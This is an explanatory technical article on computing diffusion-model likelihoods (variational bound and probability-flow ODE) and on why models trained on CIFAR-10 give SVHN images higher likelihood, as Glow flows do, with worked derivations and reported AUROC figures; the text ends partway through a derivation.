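# Whether diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN images higher likelihood, as normalizing flows do

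## How a diffusion model's likelihood is computed and used to spot unfamiliar images

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. The same network also defines a probability density over all possible images, so a researcher can compute how likely any image is under the model. Researchers can use this likelihood to spot unfamiliar images, because an image with low likelihood probably comes from a source unlike the training data.

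In 2018, using low likelihood to flag unfamiliar images failed badly for normalizing flows, an older class of generative model. Flows trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to SVHN's photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Testing whether diffusion models do the same takes some care, because a diffusion model has two different likelihoods.

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, horse and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a set of digits cropped from Google Street View pictures. People can easily tell the two sets apart, but their images have the same format. Each image is 32×32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, so a model trained on one set can process the other without any change. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, other CIFAR-10 photographs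 are in-distribution data and SVHN images are out-of-distribution data, or outliers.

Christopher Bishop argued in 1994 that we should put little trust in a neural network's output in regions where the training set had few examples. He proposed fitting a density to the training inputs and flagging any new input where that density is low. One can set the cutoff without any examples of outliers, for instance so that 5% of held-out CIFAR-10 photographs fall below it.

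### Density, dequantization and bits per dimension

A density p assigns a non-negative number to every point of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space and integrates to one over the whole space. The probability of a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a density can exceed one, and its value depends on the units of the pixels. "Likelihood" here means the model's density at an image, wherever the image comes from.

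Pixel values are whole numbers, which causes trouble for a continuous density. As *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out, a model can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods on such data, even on test images. It only has to put ever narrower spikes on the integers. The usual remedy is dequantization: add to each pixel value an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that x becomes y = x + u. *Flow++* (2019) writes out why this works. Integrating the density over the unit cube that starts at x gives a proper probability for the original image,

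P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du.

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the mean of log p(x + u) over the added noise is at most log P(x). P(x) is the total probability inside the cube, which cannot exceed one even if the density spikes there, so log P(x) is at most zero.

Results are usually given in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by 3,072. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 values of every pixel scores exactly 8. If the software rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1, one has to add 8 back to the score for the change of units. *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) lists scores on CIFAR-10 test images of 3.35 for the flow Glow and 2.65 for its own diffusion model. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension comes to about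 307 bits for a whole image, a factor of roughly 10⁹² in likelihood.

A normalizing flow gets its likelihood from the change-of-variables formula. The flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) with a simple density π, usually a Gaussian, and

log p(x) = log π(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. If f stretches a small neighbourhood of images over a large part of the Gaussian, that neighbourhood receives a lot of probability for its size, so its density is high. Glow's inverted ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is based on the sum of these two terms.

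### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model starts from a fixed recipe for ruining images. At time t the noisy version of a clean image x is

z(t) = α(t) x + σ(t) ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, one independent value per pixel. The ratio α²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR(t), and it falls as t grows. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 in the first step to 0.02 in the last, on pixels scaled to run from −1 to 1. By the end almost nothing of the picture remains. The mismatch between the final noisy images and pure Gaussian noise costs about 0.00001 bits per dimension. Their scheme shrinks the image while the noise grows ("variance preserving"). In the "variance exploding" alternative α stays at 1 and the noise simply swamps the picture.

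The network takes z(t) and t as inputs and returns an estimate x̂ of the clean image. Training minimises the squared error, and under that criterion the best possible x̂ is the average of all clean images that could have produced z(t), each weighted by its plausibility. Many implementations return an estimate ε̂ of the noise instead, which carries the same information because the equation above turns one into the other. There is also a third reading. The score is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, ∇ log p(z, t), a vector that points towards places where such images are denser. At the optimum,

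score = (α x̂ − z) / σ² = −ε̂ / σ.

When α = 1, the score is the network's estimate of the clean image minus the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. Kingma and colleagues treat the denoiser, noise predictor and score as three equally valid ways to describe the same model. The denoiser is easiest to use when deriving the variational bound, and the score is easiest to use when deriving the probability-flow likelihood.

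### The variational bound

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and draws a series of successively cleaner versions, each from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the network. A decoder then produces whole-number pixels. The likelihood of an image x is the probability that this process ends at x, integrated over all possible series of noisy intermediates. Ho and colleagues compute a bound on the likelihood because this integral is intractable.

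Write z for the whole series of noisy versions, q(z | x) for the probability that the ruining recipe produces it from x, and p(x, z) for the probability that the generative model produces the series and then x. The likelihood is the average of p(x, z)/q(z | x) over series drawn from q. Jensen's inequality gives

log p(x) ≥ average over q of [log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)].

The right-hand side is the variational bound, or ELBO (evidence lower bound). Both processes move one noise level at a time, and so the logarithms break up into a sum over levels:

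−log p(x) ≤ prior term + decoder term + Σ KL( q(z(s) | z(t), x) ‖ p(z(s) | z(t)) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The noise level s is the one just below t. The prior term is the tiny mismatch between the noisiest version of the image and pure noise. The decoder term measures how improbable the exact pixel values are given the least noisy version.

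Each KL term compares two Gaussians of equal variance. The first, q(z(s) | z(t), x), describes where the slightly cleaner version must have been, given the noisier version and the true image. Its mean is a weighted sum of z(t) and x. The model uses the same formula with x̂ in place of x. For Gaussians of equal variance w², the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2w². The z(t) parts cancel and leave c² ‖x − x̂‖² / 2w², where c is the weight on x. If τ² = σ(t)² − (α(t)/α(s))² σ(s)² stands for the noise variance that enters between s and t, then c = α(s) τ² / σ(t)² and w² = τ² σ(s)² / σ(t)². Substituting,

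c² / 2w² = α(s)² τ² / (2 σ(s)² σ(t)²) = ½ [α(s)²/σ(s)² − α(t)²/σ(t)²].

So each term equals ½ [SNR(s) − SNR(t)] ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over the noise. As the number of levels goes to infinity, the sum becomes an integral of the squared denoising error over the signal-to-noise ratio, the form Kingma and colleagues derive. An image gets a high bound if the network restores it accurately across the noise levels, with each level's error weighted by its SNR difference. The formula has no term for what the image shows, such as a frog or a digit.

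Ho and colleagues trained their best image generator without these weights, minimising the plain squared error of ε̂. It produced better images than a network trained on the bound itself, but its bound was slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70. Anyone who scores images with the proper bound on a model of this kind is therefore using loss weights that were not used in training. Ho and colleagues' decoder integrates a Gaussian over the width of each pixel value, so this version of the bound applies to the original integers and needs no dequantization noise.

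The bound falls short of the log-likelihood by a KL divergence between the distribution of noisy series that the forward noising process produces from x and the distribution that the model would infer from x. This gap can differ from image to image, so two images could in principle rank one way by the bound and the other way by the likelihood. The bound also depends on the number of noise levels. Kingma and colleagues measured 7.54 bits per dimension for a continuous-time CIFAR-10 model with 10 levels, 2.90 with 100, and 2.65 in the limit of infinitely many.

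Sampling error is a more practical problem. Evaluating the bound usually requires drawing random noise levels and random noise, so the result for a single image varies widely. The same paper reports a per-image variance of 0.53 with its learned noise schedule and 31.6 with the schedule of Ho and colleagues adjusted to the same endpoints. The standard deviations are therefore about 0.7 and 5.6 bits per dimension, for a bound of 2.66. Averages over thousands of images are still reliable with this much variation, but ranking single images requires many draws for each.

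### The probability-flow likelihood

The second route removes the randomness. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe the ruining of an image as a continuous process. In each short interval dt the image drifts by f(x, t) dt and receives Gaussian noise of variance g(t)² dt. The density p of the noisy images then changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation,

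∂p/∂t = −∇·(f p) + ½ g² ∇²p.

The first term carries probability along with the drift, and the second spreads it out. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the spreading term can move inside the first one:

∂p/∂t = −∇·(v p), with v = f − ½ g² ∇log p.

This is the equation for a fluid that flows with velocity v and does not diffuse. So images that follow the deterministic equation dx/dt = v(x, t) have the same density at every time as images evolving under random noise. Song and colleagues call this equation the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). The only unknown in v is the score, which the network estimates.

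Follow one image along the flow. Its log density changes at the rate (∂p/∂t + v·∇p)/p, and inserting the fluid equation reduces this to −∇·v. Density thins out where the flow expands. Integrating from the image at time 0 to noise at time T gives

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(x(t), t) dt.

To compute an image's log-likelihood, one runs the probability flow ODE forward from the image to a noise vector, then adds the log of that vector's Gaussian density to the integral of the ODE's divergence along the path. This is the continuous form of the change-of-variables formula. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) therefore classes the ODE as a continuous normalizing flow, so its likelihoods can be compared fairly directly with Glow's.

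The divergence ∇·v is the expensive part. It equals the trace of the matrix J of partial derivatives of v, and for a 32×32 colour image J has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, some 9.4 million, at every step of the solver. The Hutchinson estimator avoids building it. Take a random vector e whose entries have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. Then

E[eᵀ J e] = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ E[eᵢ eⱼ] = Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ,

because all the off-diagonal terms average to zero. Automatic differentiation delivers the product eᵀJ for about the price of one more evaluation of v. Following *FFJORD* (2018), which introduced the device for flows of this kind, implementations can keep one vector e for a whole run of the solver, so that the equation stays deterministic during the run and the estimate of the log density stays unbiased. The entries of e are usually Gaussian or random signs. Better estimators exist. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation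 in Generative Modeling* (2025) put one called Hutch++ into FFJORD and obtained faster convergence on a toy distribution of two spirals, though it computed the reported test losses with the exact trace.

Song and colleagues solved the equation with a standard adaptive method (Runge–Kutta, error tolerances of 0.00001) and averaged five runs over the test set. They started at t = 0.00001 because the equations become unstable at zero. Their best model reached 2.99 bits per dimension on uniformly dequantized CIFAR-10. They list 3.28 for the DDPM of Ho and colleagues, compared with a bound of 3.75. Part of that gap may come from a difference in the data, because the 3.75 is for integer pixels and the 3.28 is for pixels with uniform noise added.

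This likelihood, which papers call "exact", is exact for the density that the deterministic equation defines with the network's score, up to solver and estimator error. The random denoising process defines a different density. The two would agree if the score were perfect, but no trained network's score is. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that, with an imperfect score, a small value of the usual training loss does not guarantee that the deterministic model is close to the data. The model's behaviour on outliers is even less certain, because training never tests the score there.

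Dequantization also creates a mismatch between training and evaluation. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) observes that the model is trained on pixels with slight Gaussian noise but evaluated on pixels with uniform noise, which degrades the measured likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still lists this gap as a problem. One can train a second network to choose the dequantization noise, but this takes extra computation. The mismatch affects a comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN only if it lowers the likelihood of one set more than the other, which is possible because the two sets differ in fine texture.

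### A case one can solve by hand

Take data with a single dimension, distributed as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Add noise with no drift until the noise variance, n, has grown from 0 to σ². At each moment the noisy data follow a Gaussian with variance s² + n, and the score is −x/(s² + n). Using n as the clock, so that g² = 1, the probability-flow equation reads

dx/dn = ½ x / (s² + n).

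Dividing by x and integrating gives ln x = ½ ln(s² + n) + constant, or

x(n) = x(0) √((s² + n)/s²).

Every point moves outwards and keeps its distance from the centre as measured in standard deviations. The divergence is the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x, which is ½/(s² + n), and its integral from 0 to σ² is ½ ln((s² + σ²)/s²). The log density at the endpoint is

−½ ln(2π(s² + σ²)) − x(σ²)²/(2(s² + σ²)) = −½ ln(2π(s² + σ²)) − x(0)²/(2s²).

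Adding the integral turns s² + σ² inside the logarithm back into s²:

log p₀(x(0)) = −½ ln(2πs²) − x(0)²/(2s²),

which is the log density of the original Gaussian. With s = 1, σ² = 3 and x(0) = 1, the point ends at 2, where the log density is −2.112. The flow contributes 0.693, and the sum, −1.419, is the standard Gaussian's log density at 1. In practice nobody knows the exact final distribution, and software for the variance-exploding process uses a Gaussian of variance σ² at the end, an error that fades as σ² outgrows s².

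### Scoring the alarm

The usual measure of how well the likelihoods separate the two sets is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random outlier looks more unusual than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting half. Here "more unusual" means lower likelihood, or more bits per dimension. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images score 3.0 and 3.4 bits per dimension, and two SVHN images score 2.2 and 3.2. The SVHN image has the higher score in only one of the four possible pairs (3.2 against 3.0), so the AUROC is 0.25. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that outliers tend to have higher likelihood than in-distribution images.

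Treating high likelihood, instead of low, as the sign of an outlier changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, because it reverses the ranking in every pair of one outlier and one familiar image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN using the variational bound, which would become 0.909 under the reversed rule.

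A real detector cannot achieve that second number, because in unsupervised detection, as Heng and colleagues define it, the scoring rule may draw only on knowledge of the in-distribution data. A designer can learn from CIFAR-10 photographs how their likelihoods are spread, but not whether the next outlier will have a higher or lower likelihood. Someone who reversed the sign after looking at SVHN would pass images of random static as familiar, since static has extremely low likelihood under a model of photographs. An AUROC of 0.091 does prove that the likelihoods carry information about the source of an image, but it does not make likelihood a usable detector in either direction.

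The typicality test is two-sided, so it avoids the choice of sign. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, about 0.72 bits per dimension above its level at an average sample. But samples almost never fall near the centre, because their squared distance from it is about 3,072, give or take 78. A point at the exact centre is therefore an outlier even though it has the highest likelihood. The test computes the mean negative log-likelihood H over in-distribution images and flags an image x whenever |−log p(x) − H| exceeds a threshold, which can again be set using only held-out in-distribution images. The same rule works for a batch of images, using the batch's average negative log-likelihood. Heng and colleagues apply a similar test to statistics other than likelihood. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of a statistic's values on the training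 set and flag test images whose values fall where the curve is low.

A two-sided test separates the two sets less well than a one-sided test whose direction is known in advance. If the negative log-likelihoods of both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a one-sided AUROC of a becomes a two-sided AUROC of a² + (1 − a)². This is because an outlier lies further from H than an in-distribution image exactly when the sum and difference of their deviations from H have the same sign, and the sum and difference are independent when the widths are equal. For a = 0.091, the two-sided AUROC is about 0.83, which is decent but below the 0.909 possible if the direction were known. For a = 0.25, it is only 0.63.

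## The original failure: a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's proposal on the image generators of the time. Their main model was a Glow small enough to fit on one graphics card, with three blocks of eight coupling layers each. A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged and feeds that half to a neural network, whose outputs shift and rescale the other half. They trained the model on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, then scored the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images and some artificial inputs.

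| Input | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| Every pixel value at 128 (flat gray) | 0.589 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 |

The flow gives SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. Overfitting cannot be the reason, because even the training images score about one bit per dimension worse than SVHN. In the histograms of Nalisnick and colleagues, the whole SVHN distribution sits at higher likelihoods, so a few outliers do not explain the gap either. They gave no AUROC, but Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, later measured 0.088 for their own Glow and 0.126 for PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

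The flow's likelihood can still detect some images unlike its training data, such as random static, which gets a far lower likelihood than either CIFAR-10 or SVHN images. The likelihood fails to flag plain images, and a flat gray square gets the highest likelihood of all.

The failure also occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images and gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood, as out-of-distribution detection requires. Schirrmeister and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.983 for that direction. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the inversion in a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), which scored 2.958 bits per dimension on its own test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Glows trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA or on ImageNet photographs also gave SVHN higher likelihood than their own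 test images. The inversion of CIFAR-10 and SVHN also appeared in a PixelCNN and in a variational autoencoder, which decodes images from a compressed code and, like a diffusion model, has a variational bound on its likelihood.

### Latent density, volume and training time

Nalisnick and colleagues separately plotted the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood, latent density and volume change. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would want. But the volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by more than enough to make its total likelihood higher.

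The volume term therefore seemed to be the cause. As a control, they trained a Glow in which the volume term could not favour one image over another. Its coupling layers only shift their inputs, which leaves volume unchanged, and its remaining layers, which mix the three colour channels at each pixel, change volume by the same factor for every image. SVHN still received higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images.

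In this constant-volume Glow, SVHN's entire advantage has to come from the latent density, which favoured CIFAR-10 in the ordinary Glow. How a flow's log-likelihood divides between the latent density and the volume term depends on the coordinates the flow learns, so attributing the advantage to either term explains little. The same caution applies to the two terms of a diffusion model's probability-flow likelihood.

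Chance in training a single network doesn't explain SVHN's higher likelihood well either. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows from different random starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, and the histograms hardly changed. They also found that SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

### The pixel-variance argument

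Their own explanation starts from a Taylor expansion. Write p* for the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, q for that of SVHN images and p for the model. Expand log p to second order around some image x₀, average over each distribution and subtract. The constant term cancels, which leaves

E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ gᵀ(m_q − m_p*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)].

Here g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, the m's are the mean images of the two sets, and the Σ's are their covariances around x₀. If the two sets share a mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term is zero. Nalisnick and colleagues defend the assumption of a shared mean with measurements showing that every pixel mean of SVHN lies within the range of CIFAR-10's pixel means, and that the largest difference at any pixel is below 38 of the 256 levels.

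The argument so far requires only a twice-differentiable density, so it covers diffusion models as well as flows. But the expansion is accurate only near x₀, and photographs lie far from the average photograph. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that the approximation amounts to replacing the model with a Gaussian.

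To get the sign of the remaining term one needs to know H, and here Nalisnick and colleagues turn to the constant-volume Glow. Its volume term has no derivatives. They also set the second derivatives of the flow f to zero and treat the pixels as uncorrelated. With a Gaussian latent density of variance σ², each colour channel c then contributes a curvature of −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends only on the colour-mixing weights. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

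(1/2σ²) [α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6)].

The larger number in each bracket is CIFAR-10's pixel variance in that channel, and the smaller is SVHN's. Pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, and the variances are summed over the 1,024 positions. The first channel's variances correspond to standard deviations of about 63 levels for CIFAR-10 and 56 for SVHN. All three differences are positive, so the formula predicts higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned. In the words of the paper, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The sign stays the same for any latent density whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, such as a Laplace or logistic density.

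Setting the second derivatives of f to zero is a stronger assumption than it appears. The shift in a coupling layer is the output of a neural network that takes the other half of the image as input, so after two or more such layers f is no longer linear in the pixels, even though its volume term is constant. If f were linear, the model would be a single Gaussian. The assumption fails more clearly for an ordinary Glow, because the volume term depends on the image and its curvature could have either sign. The same is true of a diffusion model with a nonlinear denoiser, since the divergence of its probability flow varies from image to image.

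Two observations in the same paper fit the argument. ImageNet has the highest pixel variance of the colour sets tested, and a Glow trained on it gave ImageNet test images lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images and much lower likelihood than SVHN images. When Nalisnick and colleagues "grayed" images by moving every pixel value towards 128, likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But graying weakens edges and texture as well as lowering overall variance, so the rise could come from lower variance or from greater smoothness.

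The likelihood ranking of two datasets depends on the model as well as on their pixel variances. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sneakers, once with the usual Gaussian latent density and once with a mixture of two components, one per class. The mixture raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, which made the digits less likely than the clothing, although the pixel variances of both sets were unchanged. Mixtures also lowered the likelihood of SVHN under models trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. These results do not refute the variance formula, because its argument does not cover mixture latent densities.

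*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) provides a second counterexample, using a model that generates images by running a convolutional classifier in reverse. Trained on CIFAR-10, the model gave its highest likelihoods to images with dull backgrounds and its lowest to those with high contrast, much as Glow would. Yet the mean log-likelihood was lower for SVHN (−59.6) than for CIFAR-10 test images (−55.6), though the two distributions overlapped heavily. It was also lower for CelebA faces (−58.7), which the researchers had multiplied by 0.8 to bring their variance below that of CIFAR-10. These likelihoods are approximate lower bounds dominated by reconstruction error, so they are only loosely comparable with Glow's.

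### How large a gap variance can explain

Nalisnick and colleagues derive the sign of the gap but not its size, because the α's are free. The size estimates in this subsection are this reference's own calculations.

The simplest model that has the right variances is an independent Gaussian for every pixel value, fitted to CIFAR-10. If the pixel variance is v for CIFAR-10 and w for SVHN, and the means are equal, SVHN's log-likelihood is higher than CIFAR-10's by ½(1 − w/v) nats per pixel value on average. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The ratios w/v for the three channels are 0.801, 0.890 and 0.787. Averaging over channels gives 0.087 nats, or 0.125 bits per dimension. Glow's gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is more than eight times as large.

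Even 0.125 is a high estimate, because a difference δ between the means reduces SVHN's advantage by δ²/2v. A uniform difference of about 26 levels would cancel the predicted advantage, and that is well below the limit of 38 that Nalisnick and colleagues report for the largest difference.

Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, of course, and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could do better. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10 and d = 3,072. Then

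−log p(x) = ½ log det(2πΣ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The quadratic form averages Tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d over CIFAR-10, whether or not the images follow a Gaussian, and it is at least zero for any other image. The average log-likelihood of a set of outliers can therefore exceed CIFAR-10's by at most d/2 nats, which is 0.5 nats or 0.72 bits per dimension, and it reaches that limit only if every outlier is identical to the mean image. SVHN's advantage under Glow is about 1.5 times this limit, and the flat gray image's advantage, 2.875 bits per dimension, is four times the limit.

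The ceiling also applies to simple diffusion models whose denoiser is a linear function of the noisy image plus a constant. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, give the best denoiser for Gaussian data. It splits the noisy image's deviation from the mean μ along the principal axes of the covariance Σ. On an axis where the data have variance λ, it keeps the fraction λ/(λ + n) of the deviation, where n is the noise variance. This is also the best linear denoiser for non-Gaussian data, because a linear denoiser's expected squared error depends only on the data's mean and covariance and the noise variance.

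The variational bound of such a model follows in a few lines. Suppose a clean image deviates from the mean by a along one axis, and noise is added without shrinking the image, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/n. The denoiser's average squared error on that axis is

a² n²/(λ + n)² + λ² n/(λ + n)².

Only the first part depends on the image. The bound takes half the error and integrates it over the signal-to-noise ratio, whose steps have size dn/n², so the image's own contribution is

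½ ∫₀^∞ a²/(λ + n)² dn = a²/2λ.

Summed over all axes, this is the quadratic term of the Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The probability-flow likelihood gives the same result, for the same reason as in the earlier one-dimensional example. A linear denoiser makes the flow linear, so its divergence is the same for every image and the model is in effect a constant-volume flow. Under either likelihood, a linear diffusion model fitted to CIFAR-10 can therefore give SVHN a log-likelihood at most 0.72 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's.

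Anything beyond that has to come from a trained denoiser's nonlinearity. Wang and Vastola found that trained networks closely matched the Gaussian formula at moderate and high noise, so the formula could replace the first 15 to 30% of sampling steps while image quality stayed high. At low noise, a mixture of Gaussians described the networks better.

A mixture can exceed the ceiling because its components can have different widths, whereas a single Gaussian has one fixed width per axis. If one component describes smooth images, whose deviations on every axis are half the usual size, its log-density at a typical smooth image is higher by log₂ 2, or one bit per dimension. Deviations a quarter of the usual size raise it by two bits, and the gain keeps growing as the deviations shrink, until the dequantization noise limits it.

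### Low-level features that all photographs share

Schirrmeister and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on overall variance. Convolutional networks trained on any set of photographs learn much the same local regularities, mainly that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and these regularities account for most of the likelihood. SVHN images are smoother than CIFAR-10 images, so they get higher likelihoods whichever set the network was trained on.

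They first built a crude score without a neural network. For every pixel, they took the difference from the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, estimated the density of these differences with a 100-bin histogram, and summed the log densities over the image. The differences cluster around zero in all the sets they examined, most tightly in SVHN. This score ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 images much as Glow did, with a rank correlation above 0.83. Small Glows restricted to 8×8 patches matched the full Glows' rankings even more closely, with a correlation above 0.95.

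The choice of training set made little difference to how the Glows ranked images by likelihood. Glows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or 80 Million Tiny Images had rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Agreement between the CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images Glows is expected because CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, but the SVHN Glow also agreed with the CIFAR-10 Glow, even though one was trained on house numbers and the other on images that include animals.

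To separate texture from content, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The amplitudes determine how much fine and coarse detail the image has, and the phases largely determine where the edges lie, so the result looks like the image that supplied the phases. Glow's likelihoods for the combined images had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihoods for images with the same amplitudes, but below 0.05 with those for images with the same phases.

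This account could also explain a gap of the observed size. When a model predicts each pixel from its surroundings, the likelihood depends mainly on the size of the prediction errors, and the pixel's total variance matters little. If the model narrows its predictions in smooth regions, errors 2.1 times smaller would reduce the negative log-likelihood by 1.075 bits per dimension (again this reference's own arithmetic). The pixel standard deviations of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by only about a tenth, but the differences between neighboring pixels could easily vary more between the two datasets. The rank correlations from Schirrmeister and colleagues establish that local smoothness orders the images as Glow does, but they don't measure how much of the 1.075 bits it explains. Compressed file size, another measure of how predictable an image is, also tracks the likelihoods.

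The network architecture also contributes. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers and trained on Fashion-MNIST, the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

A convolutional Glow contains the information needed to tell the sets apart. It outputs its latent vector in three portions, at resolutions of 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood contribution of the 16×16 portion alone gives an AUROC of 0.070, and that of the 4×4 portion gives 0.929. The 4×4 portion depends more on the object's overall shape, but its contribution varies over a much smaller range, so the finer portions dominate the sum. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a second Glow, trained on Tiny Images, removes much of what the two models' likelihoods have in common and gives an AUROC of 0.939. Schirrmeister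 and colleagues started all the CIFAR-10 networks here from weights trained on Tiny Images, which may help the subtraction work.

### Contrast and diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published a graying test on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The closest work is *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* by Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025). They trained a network on 64×64 ImageNet images with the denoising objective of a diffusion model, plus a second objective that keeps the densities at different noise levels consistent. The network outputs an image's negative log density directly, without integration. It averages 3.36 bits per dimension, which is in the range of good diffusion models on that dataset, and two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same probability to each image.

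Probability fell as an image's dynamic range grew, and hardly changed with its brightness. Sparse images had the highest probabilities and densely textured ones the lowest. The effect of dynamic range agrees with the graying test on Glow. The weak effect of brightness counts against the independent-pixel version of the variance argument, in which each pixel lowers the probability more the further it is from the mean. A Gaussian with full covariance could still fit this result, because brightness varies a lot between photographs, so changing it would lower the probability only slightly.

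Graying images and measuring how much their likelihood rises under a CIFAR-10 diffusion model could help distinguish between the explanations. Under a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, halving every image's deviation from the mean removes three quarters of the quadratic term, which raises the log-likelihood by 0.54 bits per dimension on average. Further graying could add at most another 0.18 bits. A model that adapts to the smoothness of each image could gain nearly a full bit per dimension from the first halving and nearly another from the second.

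## The variational bound of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model on SVHN and other image sets

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 ranks SVHN images above CIFAR-10 images about as consistently as Glow does. Heng and colleagues computed the negative variational bound of a published CIFAR-10 model on the training images of both sets and obtained an AUROC of 0.091. This means that a random SVHN image has a higher bound on its likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about 91% of the time. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured a similar AUROC of 0.088 for Glow.

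An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the bounds of both sets were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.091 would put their averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart, but it would not give the size of a standard deviation in bits. Heng and colleagues show histograms but report no averages, so their result cannot be compared with Glow's gap of 1.075 bits per dimension.

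Evaluating the model on CIFAR-10 training images should have favoured CIFAR-10. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 128 images each, so the network processed each CIFAR-10 training image about 1,280 times. Any memorisation would raise the bound of those images, but SVHN images, which were not used in training, still had a higher bound.

### The network and its bound

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) introduced the model in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, where they aimed to improve the likelihoods of the DDPM of Ho and colleagues. Ecosyste.ms' *improved-diffusion* page, which reproduces the instructions for the released code, gives the CIFAR-10 settings as 128 base channels, three residual blocks at each resolution, a dropout rate of 0.3, and 4,000 noise levels. Judging by the names of the weight files, the model has about 50 million parameters.

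Nichol and Dhariwal also replaced the noise schedule with one in which α², the fraction of the image's variance that survives, follows a squared cosine. It falls almost linearly in the middle of the process and changes slowly at both ends. The older schedule destroys small images too early. When they used a network trained on the older schedule, they could skip up to a fifth of the denoising steps with little loss of image quality.

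Their third change affects the bound directly. Ho and colleagues fixed the variance of each denoising step, whereas this network predicts a variance for every pixel value. Let w² be the variance of the true Gaussian at one step, v² the predicted variance and m the difference between the two means. The KL term for one pixel value is then

½ [ln(v²/w²) + (w² + m²)/v² − 1].

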